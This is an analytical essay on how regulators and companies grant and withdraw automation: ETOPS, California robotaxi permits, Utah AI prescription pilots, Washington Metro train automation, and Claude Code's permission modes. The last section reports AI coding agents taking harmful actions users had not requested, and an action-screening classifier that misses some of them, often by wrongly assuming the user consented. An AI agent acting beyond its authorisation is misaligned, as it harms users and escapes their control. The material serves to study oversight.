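A third route combines the two, requiring 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the early ETOPS work. Even without a shutdown, 15,000 hours would show only that the shutdown rate is below 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180-minute ETOPS. The service hours are mainly useful for exposing faults that testing missed.

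### California's robotaxi permits

California grants permission for driverless cars in similar steps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company must first test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to deploy the cars commercially.

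The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a company to drive at least 50,000 miles autonomously on public roads throughout the intended operating domain before removing the safety driver. Commercial deployment requires another 50,000 miles without a driver. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, of which up to 400,000 may be in other states.

Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in ten days. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, a car as safe as a human would average 0.2 over that distance. A car five times as dangerous would average one, with a 37% chance of having none. Waymo's evidence on injury crashes covers more than 5,000 times that distance. The mileage requirement therefore excludes companies with hardly any experience but cannot show that a car is safe.

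Other parts of the application require most of the judgement. The company has to report its collisions and sudden braking over the previous year, along with any system failures or immobilised cars. For deployment, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The department may ask outside experts to review it.

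The department approves deployment if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules do not define this phrase. This lets officials respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But outsiders cannot check a decision about unreasonable risk the way they can check whether an engine meets a standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours.

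The conditions for permission also cover supporting infrastructure. Since July 2026, a company has had to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes of an electronic notice from emergency officials. San Francisco's emergency services had asked Waymo for this after the power cut.

### Lower visibility for automatic landings

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's automatic landing system once, but each airline must then qualify to use it in thick fog. Under EU-OPS, the European airline rules of the late 2000s, an airline new to such landings worked through progressively lower visibility minima, the lowest visibility along the runway in which its crews could land.

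| Stage | Lowest visibility along the runway | Experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instrument approach | 550 metres | None of this kind |
| Category II or IIIA | 300 or 200 metres | 6 months of ordinary instrument approaches on that aircraft type |
| Category IIIB | 75 metres | 6 months of Category II or IIIA |

The airline also had to complete approaches and landings with the equipment. It generally needed at least 30 if its pilots had to see the runway by a height of 50 feet or more, and 100 if they could descend further before seeing it or did not have to see it at all. By the rule of three, 100 successful landings show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, not that it is below one in ten million. That was enough because the manufacturer had already supplied the evidence about the aircraft. The airline's landings tested its maintenance, crew training and procedures,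 where a serious weakness would probably cause trouble more often than once in 30 landings.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, under a 12-month agreement that suspends some of the state's licensing rules. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The AI checks pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, which limits the damage from a mistake.

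Accounts of the first step differ. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Doctronic, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and then a random 10%. But Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients, with no separate count for each category. Healthesystems, which manages drug benefits, describes the later phases as a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, followed by monthly reviews.

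Two other Utah pilots have similar gates. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) covers Nolla, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

| Company | Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews afterwards | Long-term checks |
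|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Monthly review |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10%, monthly |

As long as a physician approves each prescription, the system is still in manual operation. Once the physician reviews prescriptions only after they are issued, the system is under exception oversight, even if every one is reviewed, because the patient may already be taking the medicine. None of the three pilots has a stage of supervised automation between these two.

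Legion's gate is the most precise, but 250 cases are too few to separate good systems from slightly worse ones reliably. A system passes if physicians disagree with it in at most four cases. One that physicians agree with 97% of the time would pass about one time in eight, and one they agree with 99% of the time would fail about one time in nine.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The 97% figure is too generous, because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, and second physicians might also have questioned some renewals that the first had approved. Even at 97%, Doctronic would not have met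 Legion's standard.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways a user might trick the system, but the office thought harm to typical users unlikely.

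The pilot also caused a dispute over who should decide whether physician reviews could stop. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, which answered the concern about immediate danger but not the question of who should decide. The state kept the program, removed two drugs from its list and set up a working group with the board. For Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

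Doctronic had not passed the first gate by October, nine months into the agreement. According to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), physicians still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

### From every case to a sample

Moving from full review to a sample saves most of the reviewers' time, but it also delays the discovery of new problems. Suppose an AI renews 100 prescriptions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A software update then doubles the error rate to 2%. Reviewers need to look at about 800 cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the new rate from bad luck. The delay is

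**days to notice = cases needed ÷ (cases per day × share reviewed)**

If the error rate instead jumps to 5%, about 90 cases are enough.

| Share reviewed | Days to notice a rise to 2% | Extra errors by then | Days to notice a rise to 5% | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 80 | 80 | 9 | 36 |
| 1% | 800 | 800 | 90 | 360 |

With a 10% sample, the doubled error rate would stay hidden for nearly three months. If reviewers check the sample only once a month, as in Nolla's final stage, the delay could be a few weeks longer. The figures are also based on reviewers recognising every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need roughly twice as many cases.

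The effect on patients is larger than the table suggests, because the table shows only how long it takes to notice the trend. When a physician checks every renewal in advance, most of the extra errors never reach a patient. When reviewers check a 10% sample afterwards, all of the extra errors reach patients, and the reviewers find at most one in ten.

Even a severe fault can stay hidden if it affects only one drug. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs. If the 100 daily renewals were spread evenly across them, a 10% sample would include any given drug about once every 19 days. If the AI began to get every renewal of one drug wrong, perhaps because it stopped asking about a necessary blood test, an average of about ten patients would get a wrong renewal before a reviewer saw one. The delay could be far longer for drugs that are renewed much less often.

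Reviewers can find such faults sooner, without reading more cases overall, by taking a minimum number from each drug, sampling more of the cases where a mistake would be serious, and returning to full review for a few hundred cases after each software update. A purely random sample is still useful for estimating the overall error rate, because a sample weighted towards difficult cases will overstate it unless reviewers correct for the weighting.

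### Months, miles and easy measures

An operator may meet a time-based requirement after very little use. An airline that makes one ETOPS flight a week meets a 12-month requirement with 52 flights, while one that makes ten a day meets it with 3,650. A year without failures is evidence of a failure rate below about 1 in 17 flights for the first airline and 1 in 1,200 for the second. The FAA can shorten the period for airlines with equivalent experience, which helps busy airlines, but airlines with few flights can still qualify on little evidence.

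A gate based only on the amount of use can open before some problems have had time to appear, such as those caused by winter weather, worn parts or the departure of the engineers who set up the system. A robotaxi company that finishes its 50,000 miles in ten days may not have driven in rain. The best gate therefore requires both a minimum amount of use and a minimum period. Doctronic's first gate depends on the number of patients, so it did not open automatically after nine slow months.

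The choice of measure matters as much as the amount of use. California long required companies testing driverless cars to report each "disengagement", when the software or safety driver ended autonomous driving. Disengagements are easy to count, but a company can improve its figures by testing on quiet streets or, more dangerously, by telling drivers to intervene less often. Companies applying for a driverless permit must now report system failures, collisions and hard braking instead, which depend less on the driver's caution.

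The ETOPS rules guard against a similar problem. A crew might keep a faulty engine running at low power, leaving no shutdown to count. Manufacturers must therefore also list each time an engine kept running but did not deliver the thrust the crew wanted, and record how often airlines had to remove engines unexpectedly.

Agreement with a physician is also easy to measure, but it can be misleading. The physicians in Utah judged each renewal from information the AI had collected, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might agree with a renewal that was wrong. A physician who approves dozens of correct renewals in a row may also stop reading closely, as people who monitor other reliable machines do. The state could test for both problems by having a physician interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes.

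### Evidence that does not match the permission

Doctronic told Fortune that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure is for treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in only 81% of cases. The 91% agreement from the pilot is better evidence about renewals, because deciding whether someone should continue a medicine for another 90 days is a different task from deciding how to treat a new complaint.

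Even the pilot's evidence may be too narrow. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, and all 191 drugs were equally popular, about 50 drugs would not appear and most of the others would appear only once or twice. Passing the gate would still allow the AI to renew every drug on the list without prior review. If the gate required 250 renewals in each category, as Fortune reported, the evidence would match what the AI was allowed to do much more closely.

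The tested system may also differ from the one that later works alone. When the AI declined to approve a renewal, physicians considered it overly cautious in 31% of cases, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but results from the cautious version provide little evidence about the additional cases that a less cautious one would approve. The company also hopes to add injectable medicines, which it left out at first for safety reasons.

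ETOPS approval is stricter about this. It applies to one combination of aircraft and engine, in a configuration that the manufacturer must document along with the required maintenance. Experience with another aircraft can count towards the 250,000 hours, but a significant part must come from the aircraft being approved.

California requires a new application, and usually another 25,000 test miles, when a company wants to use its cars in a new area or on a new type of road, or to remove a restriction such as one on driving in bad weather. It also requires a new application if the maximum speed rises by more than 15 miles an hour. An increase from 25 to 40 miles an hour would be within that limit, although a car at 40 has more than two and a half times as much energy in a collision as it does at 25.

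The list of changes does not include new driving software or a larger fleet. A company can therefore replace the program it tested and keep its permit. Requiring 25,000 miles of testing for every update would delay safety fixes, but a shorter test after major changes would be reasonable. The department can reduce a fleet if problems appear, but a company does not have to show in advance that its remote assistants and emergency phone lines can support ten times as many cars, even though neither kept up with demand during the San Francisco power cut.

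## Withdrawing automation and restoring it

Besides setting gates for giving a system more freedom, regulators and companies have to decide when to take freedom away and how the system can regain it. Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with trains that drove themselves while an operator watched from the cab. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, suspended automatic driving after a fatal crash in 2009. Apart from a few brief restarts, it did not bring automatic driving back until December 2024.

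### A crash that automatic driving did not cause

On 22 June 2009, an automatically driven Red Line train ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station. NBC Washington reports that nine people died and 80 were injured.

Metro's signalling runs an electric current through the rails in each section of track. A train on the section changes the flow, which marks the section as occupied, and the signalling sends speed commands to the trains behind. In automatic mode the train follows these commands itself, and in manual mode the operator reads them on a display and drives accordingly. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Audit of Automatic Train Control, Signals and Signal Machines* (2021) summarises the NTSB's finding that modules in one track circuit had failed, so the signalling did not detect a stopped train. WMATA had developed a better test for such circuits after incidents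 in 2005 but had not used it across the system.

The failed equipment therefore served both modes. An operator driving by hand would have received the same wrong speed command, though someone already controlling the speed might have braked sooner on seeing the train ahead. Suspending automatic driving still made sense at first because nobody knew the cause. METRO Magazine reported that when investigators replaced the two suspect modules, the replacements showed similar anomalies. Once the NTSB had traced the crash to the track circuits, repairing and testing them was urgent for both manual and automatic driving.

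WMATA did neither job quickly. The commission's 2021 audit describes its efforts to restore automatic driving as proceeding "in fits and starts". Staff were working towards a restart without the list of safety-critical items that WMATA's own rules required, and the safety department said that certification had not begun. The audit also found that WMATA had skipped required tests of safety-critical signalling relays in 2019 and 2020, which mattered for manual driving too. The commission pointed out that the 2009 crash had followed four years without a major accident, so a quiet period did not prove that the signalling worked.

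### The Red Line restart and the refusal

The commission has overseen Metro's safety since 2019. It can suspend service, and WMATA needs its agreement before putting certain projects into use. On 9 December 2024 the commission approved automatic driving and higher speeds on the Red Line, and regular automatic service began on 15 December.

Trains immediately began to overshoot stations, 40 times in the first ten days. An overrun matters more in Washington than in many cities because most of its trains are as long as its platforms, eight cars. A train that goes too far has doors beyond the end of the platform, so it skips the stop. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) compares Metro with two unnamed American-style peers whose platforms are two cars longer than their usual trains, and which often open the doors after an overrun.

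Operators caused some of the overruns. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) reports that WMATA suspected two cab buttons were involved, one that stops the train and one that cancels the next station stop. After 15 years of driving by hand, operators were pressing them at the wrong time, and WMATA issued new instructions on 31 December. Equipment caused other overruns. Trains use coils in the track to determine how far they are from their stopping point, and at Judiciary Square station one type of car, the 7000 series, was detecting coils that were not there.

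On 3 April 2025 the commission refused to let WMATA extend automatic driving to the Green and Yellow lines. WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) record 217 overruns in automatic mode since the restart, compared with 21 in manual mode. The commission said that a train could hit track workers or equipment beyond the platform, passengers might be unable to evacuate, and police might be unable to board. WMATA projected about 360 overruns a year on the Red Line, roughly as many as in 1996, when the problem led the NTSB to recommend a systematic study. Overruns were therefore a known weakness of the original system, and WMATA could have looked for them before restarting.

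The commission did not order the Red Line back to manual driving because, its chief executive, David Mayer, told FOX 5, it wanted to give WMATA a chance to keep working on the problem. This let automation continue where it was already running while preventing the fault from spreading to more trains.

### True numbers on both sides

WMATA called automatic driving a success, while the commission said it could not be relied on to stop trains in the right place, and both had accurate figures. The table combines the figures WMATA gave its board in April with those in *Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025), a presentation by WMATA's signalling director.

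| Measure | Automatic driving | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trains passing a red signal, 15 December to early June | 0 (Red Line) | 3 (other lines) |
| Station overruns, 15 December to 5 April | 212 (Red Line) | 90 |
| Station overruns, 23 to 31 May | 28 (Green and Yellow) | 7 |
| Correct stops, 15 December to 3 June | 99.98% of 1,158,288 (Red Line) | Not given |

WMATA said that its trains make about 1.15 million stops a month, so a 99.98% success rate leaves about 230 missed stops a month, or one in 5,000. The missing figure in the last column makes that rate hard to judge, but the monthly total allows an estimate. Between mid-December and early April, trains driven by hand would have made about 3.6 million stops. They had 90 overruns, or one in 40,000 stops, which is a success rate of more than 99.99%. Over the same weeks the Red Line missed one stop in 3,200, so it overran about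 12 times as often as the trains driven by hand.

The late May figures also understate the gap. Manual trains probably made almost three times as many stops in those nine days as the Green and Yellow lines did, so the difference per stop was closer to elevenfold than fourfold.

WMATA's strongest argument concerned red signals, because a train that passes one can hit another train. On the day the commission publicly explained its refusal, it also discussed a 2024 incident in which two trains came within 400 feet of a head-on collision after an operator and a controller misunderstood each other. However, the Red Line's record of zero red-signal incidents, against three on the other lines, is weak evidence because the Red Line made only about 18% of all stops in the period. If automatic driving had made no difference, the chance that all three incidents would fall on the other lines was about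 55% (0.82³).

Even if the three incidents are taken at face value, the choice depends on how much worse it is to pass a red signal than to overrun a station. Manual trains passed about 0.6 red signals per million stops. Automatic driving on the Red Line added about 175 station overruns per million stops, or roughly 300 for each red-signal incident it prevented. Automatic driving was therefore safer if passing a red signal does, on average, more than 300 times as much harm as an overrun. With only three incidents, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 100 to 1,500.

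Neither side publicly estimated the size of either harm. WMATA argued that its peers do not treat overruns as safety events, that the federal government does not require agencies to report them, and that the rules protecting track workers do not depend on who is driving. The first argument is weak if the peers' platforms are longer than their trains. The third holds only if workers know and follow the rules. That July, WMSC found gaps in the training records of the people who supervise work on the tracks. WMATA then checked a sample of them, and WMSC reported that 88% of those with only an initial qualification lacked records to support it.

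### The price of delay

Jack McDougle, who heads the Greater Washington Board of Trade, a regional business group, argued in its *Letter to WMATA and WMSC Boards Urging Dispute Resolution Process* that WMATA and WMSC had no appeals process and no neutral party to settle disagreements over proven safety technology. He wanted mediation, published decisions and prompt, evidence-based outcomes. He also wrote that automatic driving reduces operators' fatigue and improves safety, which implies that delay harms safety, although the harms he described were mainly economic.

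The principle is right, because refusing a safer system leaves people using a more dangerous one, but this refusal probably did little harm. It delayed the Green Line's start from 13 April to 23 May. In those 40 days the Green and Yellow lines together would have made about 320,000 stops, enough to prevent about 0.2 red-signal incidents at the rate above. They would also have had about 125 station overruns at the rate of their first nine days. Most of the 15-year wait came before the commission's refusal, and much of it before the commission existed.

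### What WMATA had to supply

WMATA and WMSC held a workshop on 28 April, and on 5 May WMSC sent a list of what it needed. WMSC described the list in June and repeated most of it in the six conditions it attached when it approved the last three lines. *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (WMSC, 2025) sets out those conditions.

| Subject | Needed for the Green and Yellow lines, May | Condition for the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, June |
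|---|---|---|
| Antenna correction on 7000-series cars | A schedule for finishing it | Finish it |
| Button that cancels a station stop | A schedule for disabling it on all cars | Disable it on 7000-series cars |
| Review of overruns | A formal committee to examine every one | Continue, and document causes and remedies |
| Rule checks on staff | A process for carrying them out | Carry them out and report regularly |
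| Analysis of causes | A detailed report before final approval of the whole system | One technical analysis, using at least 180 days of data from all lines |
| Training | None listed | Review operators' training in light of the overruns and revise it |

WMATA's target of 99% stopping accuracy would have been far too loose as a condition for automatic operation. At 1.15 million stops a month, it would allow 11,500 inaccurate stops. The commission told WMATA to treat 99% as a performance baseline because it was not a safety threshold.

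The commission had also asked for extra protection for track workers, after WMATA discovered in April that something had undone part of the antenna correction. It dropped this request when WMATA explained that the key software changes would last. WMATA sent its answers on 13 May, the commission approved automatic service on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, and it began three days later. The GW Hatchet reported 37% fewer overruns in the first ten days than on the Red Line.

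The first stage lasted 159 days and the second only 23. On 10 June, commissioners heard that finding the cause of the overruns would need more testing, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025). Two days later the commission approved the remaining lines, where automatic service began on 15 June. It was reasonable to proceed before anyone had explained all the overruns, since most do no harm. But none of the six conditions set a number of overruns that would require WMATA to return to manual driving, so the commission would have to argue the case again if the fault got worse.

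### A year of automatic driving

Overruns rose again on the new lines. By April 2026, WMSC reported an average of 216 a month since June 2025, 199 of them in automatic mode, mostly with 7000-series cars. The counts do not always agree. WMSC's August 2025 minutes list 655 overruns under automatic driving by the start of that month, whereas its *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) gives 538 from January to late October. Even the lower figure is almost five times the 111 that the same inspection report gives for those months of 2024, when operators drove most trains by hand.

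WMATA's remedies included realigning the coils in the track, retraining operators and slowing trains on the approach to difficult stations. At Arlington Cemetery, engineers cut the approach speed from 65 to 50 miles an hour. WMATA had introduced higher speeds along with automatic driving, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated using the overall counts. WMATA also tried to disable the cancel button on older cars with a software update, but the result was unsatisfactory and it had to disable the buttons physically. A software change for the 7000 series followed in November. In June 2026 WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) recorded that the change was helping but did not appear to prevent all overruns.

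The benefits were also clearer by then. WMATA's *Safety & System Readiness Update* (2026) reports that the average trip fell from 25 minutes to 23.5 and the operating cost per mile from $13.25 to $12.38. Trains still overran 7.5 times a day, about one stop in 5,000, but no train in automatic mode had passed a red signal since the system-wide launch a year earlier. At the earlier manual rate, trains would have passed about eight red signals over the year's stops, or four if only half of those stops were automatic. WMATA therefore had much better evidence for its safety argument than when the dispute began.

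The comparison still favours the automation somewhat, because operators drive in the harder conditions. WMATA returns trains to manual driving in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. Approval is also incomplete. Service began on each line under a temporary-use notice, and in its 2025 review WMSC said it expected WMATA to deal with the overruns before seeking approval for the whole system.

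### Faster withdrawals: Cruise and Waymo

Two robotaxi companies lost permission much faster. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying put, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

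California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not learned of the dragging from Cruise. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

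Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding it that December, and it never carried passengers without a driver again. The software fault had a fairly narrow remedy, but Cruise also had to restore officials' trust in what it told them, which more test miles could not do.

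Fortune reports that on 11 November 2026 California withdrew part of Waymo's permission, barring its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car had crashed. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

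This limit on the operating domain fits the evidence, because Waymo's good safety record comes from city streets. A closure on a city street might cause the same mistake, but the car would be moving more slowly and have more room to stop safely.

### What should trigger a step back

| Case | What prompted the decision | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2009 | A fatal crash with an unknown cause | Automatic driving on all lines | After 15 years |
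| Washington, April 2025 | Frequent minor failures | Extension to more lines | After about six weeks |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury and a disputed account of it | All driverless service | Never |
| Waymo, 2026 | Dangerous behaviour without injuries | Freeway driving | Still paused a week later |

Waiting for injuries would have been the worst rule in the Waymo case, because a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone can kill someone the next time. A single failure that could kill should be enough to start a review, and to stop the automation wherever the same cause could lead to another failure until someone has identified that cause. The commission took a similar approach to equipment in 2021, when it ordered all 7000-series cars out of service after one derailed.

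For common, mostly harmless failures, the trigger for withdrawing automation should instead be a rate. At 7.5 overruns a day, Metro expects about 52 a week. If overruns occur independently, chance alone would produce a week with 75 or more about once in ten years. A rule that returns the worst-affected lines to manual driving after such a week would therefore catch a sudden deterioration and seldom cause a false alarm. To decide whether 52 a week is acceptable, WMATA and the commission would still need an estimate of the harm overruns cause, which was missing from their dispute in 2025.

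The fallback also affects how easy it is to withdraw automation. WMATA had an operator in every train, so manual driving was slower and more expensive but kept the service running. That made the 2009 decision easy to make and to leave in place. A robotaxi company has no drivers on board, so withdrawal means stopping the service. Cruise had a strong commercial reason to avoid a suspension, and regulators should expect such companies to be reluctant to report problems that might lead to one. The driverless Red Line that WMATA plans for the 2030s could put it in a similar position.

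### Whether the operators can take over again

Returning to manual control is safe only if people can still do the job. Driving in bad weather and around track work helps Metro's operators keep their manual skills. But the available evidence suggests that staff are weak in the rare procedures they need when equipment fails.

On the evening of 18 February 2026 a train at Capitol South station stopped receiving speed commands. Staff can move such a train by switching off its automatic protection, but then nothing will stop it if the operator makes a mistake. Metro's rules require staff to let the passengers off first, keep other trains out of the section ahead and limit the speed to 15 miles an hour unless the controller authorises otherwise. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) found that the controller followed these rules for the first train. Three more trains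 lost their speed commands at the same place within the next half-hour. The controller cleared the track ahead of each but did not impose the speed limit or have the passengers get off.

Two days later a train with its protection switched off passed a red signal near West Falls Church station. The operator had gone faster than the rules allowed, which was one contributing factor. The commission also noticed that some of the written rules for this situation contradicted each other.

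Six trains passed red signals in the first 98 days of 2026, compared with 12 in all of 2025. The commission called the increase statistically significant, but at the 2025 rate, six or more would occur by chance in about one in ten periods of that length. None of these trains was in automatic mode, so the remaining danger seems to be concentrated where people drive by hand, including in rail yards. The figures do not show that operators' skills have declined, because operators also passed red signals before automatic driving returned.

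WMATA also cannot assume that its operators were fully competent before the restart, because in 2024 the commission found that WMATA had been certifying people who should not have qualified to drive trains. WMATA has since added defined tasks and time limits to its tests, and retraining for those who fail. If operators are to be the fallback, the tests need to cover driving without automatic protection while the controller is also handling several other stopped trains.

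The button errors on the Red Line show that people need to relearn supervision as well. All 206 active Red Line operators had qualified for automatic driving by April 2025, yet some had cancelled stops by mistake.

### Restoring automation that was not at fault

When automation causes an accident, the fault determines what test it should pass before it is restored. Waymo, for example, could test its cars on many different freeway closures. By the rule of three, 300 closures without a mistake would put the failure rate below about 1%. That would be a useful start, but a rate near 1% would be too high for a fleet that meets closures every day.

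Before restoring automation after the 2009 crash, WMATA had to show that its track circuits could detect every train, a requirement that applied equally to manual driving. Keeping the trains in manual mode until then could be justified because it had operators watching the track, but only temporarily, because it also removed the automation's protection against operators who miss red signals.

The second requirement grew with time. If WMATA had restored automatic driving soon after repairing the circuits, it would have had the same cars and operators who were used to watching them. Its 33 years of experience would have been good evidence of how the system behaved. By December 2024, some of the old fleet had been replaced by 7000-series cars, introduced in 2015 during the suspension, and operators had spent years driving by hand. The signalling had also aged, and Paul Smith, the commission's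 engineering director, told WTOP that the restart had reactivated 1960s technology. WMATA was in effect introducing a new system, and the 7000-series cars went on to cause most of the overruns.

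## AI agents, from approving each action to supervising

Washington's Metro had to deal with an outdated safety record once, after 15 years. Companies that sell AI agents replace the underlying model every few months, so their safety evidence goes out of date much more often. They have also moved through the stages faster. One widely used coding agent went from asking permission for every change to having software approve most of its actions in about eighteen months.

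### Permission prompts and what replaced them

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads a program's files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes a task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the standard setting required the user to approve every file change and command. This manual operation stops users from starting a long task and walking away. According to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, the person approving becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at the same time.

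Users have three ways to avoid the prompts.

| Setting | What the agent may do without asking | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | Read files | The user, before each change or command |
| Sandbox | Anything inside an isolated environment | The user, by reading the result |
| Auto mode | Read files, edit the project and take other actions that a classifier allows | The classifier, and the user if it keeps blocking |
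| Bypass | Everything | Nobody, unless the user is watching |

In the last three settings, the stage depends on what the user does. A user who follows the work on screen and steps in is supervising it, while one who leaves and reads the result later is practising exception oversight. With the bypass setting, nothing would stop the agent from making a mistake while the user is away.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project's folder, because programmers keep a history of their files and can undo changes. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that compares the action with what the user asked for. The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken one cannot sway it. A quick first check blocks 8.5%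 of harmless actions, and a slower second check of everything it blocks reduces that to 0.4%.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a session that reaches 20 much sooner probably has a real problem. Washington's safety commission approved automatic driving without any such automatic trigger for returning to manual driving.

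### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

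Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would be a move from manual operation to supervised automation. The interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are only a rough sign of supervision. About a third of them supplied missing information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns.

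Supervision also gets harder as turns get longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and people tend to lose concentration when they watch for that long.

Many users who nominally approved each action had stopped doing so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks bypassed. When Anthropic made automatic checking the default in August, it therefore replaced a mixture of careful approval, careless approval and no approval.

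### What an approval click catches

Users accepted 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. To measure how often people would stop a harmful one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring.

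| | Testers blocked it | Testers approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

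The table also shows that using both checks would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with the roughly 16 expected if the two checks had failed independently. This suggests that some dangerous commands look harmless to both.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had no projects at stake and a programmer is more likely to notice a command that would erase a month's work. It may also overstate the classifier's performance, because the commands were obviously dangerous. On 52 risky actions from real sessions at the company, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier had recognised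 the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of changes does not authorise deleting their history.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company does not say what share of sessions the software flagged in each setting, so these figures don't show which setting had more serious harm overall. If the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would be slightly more common overall in auto mode.

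The evidence supports replacing habitual approval clicks with automatic checks, but not replacing careful review. Anthropic makes a similar distinction and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

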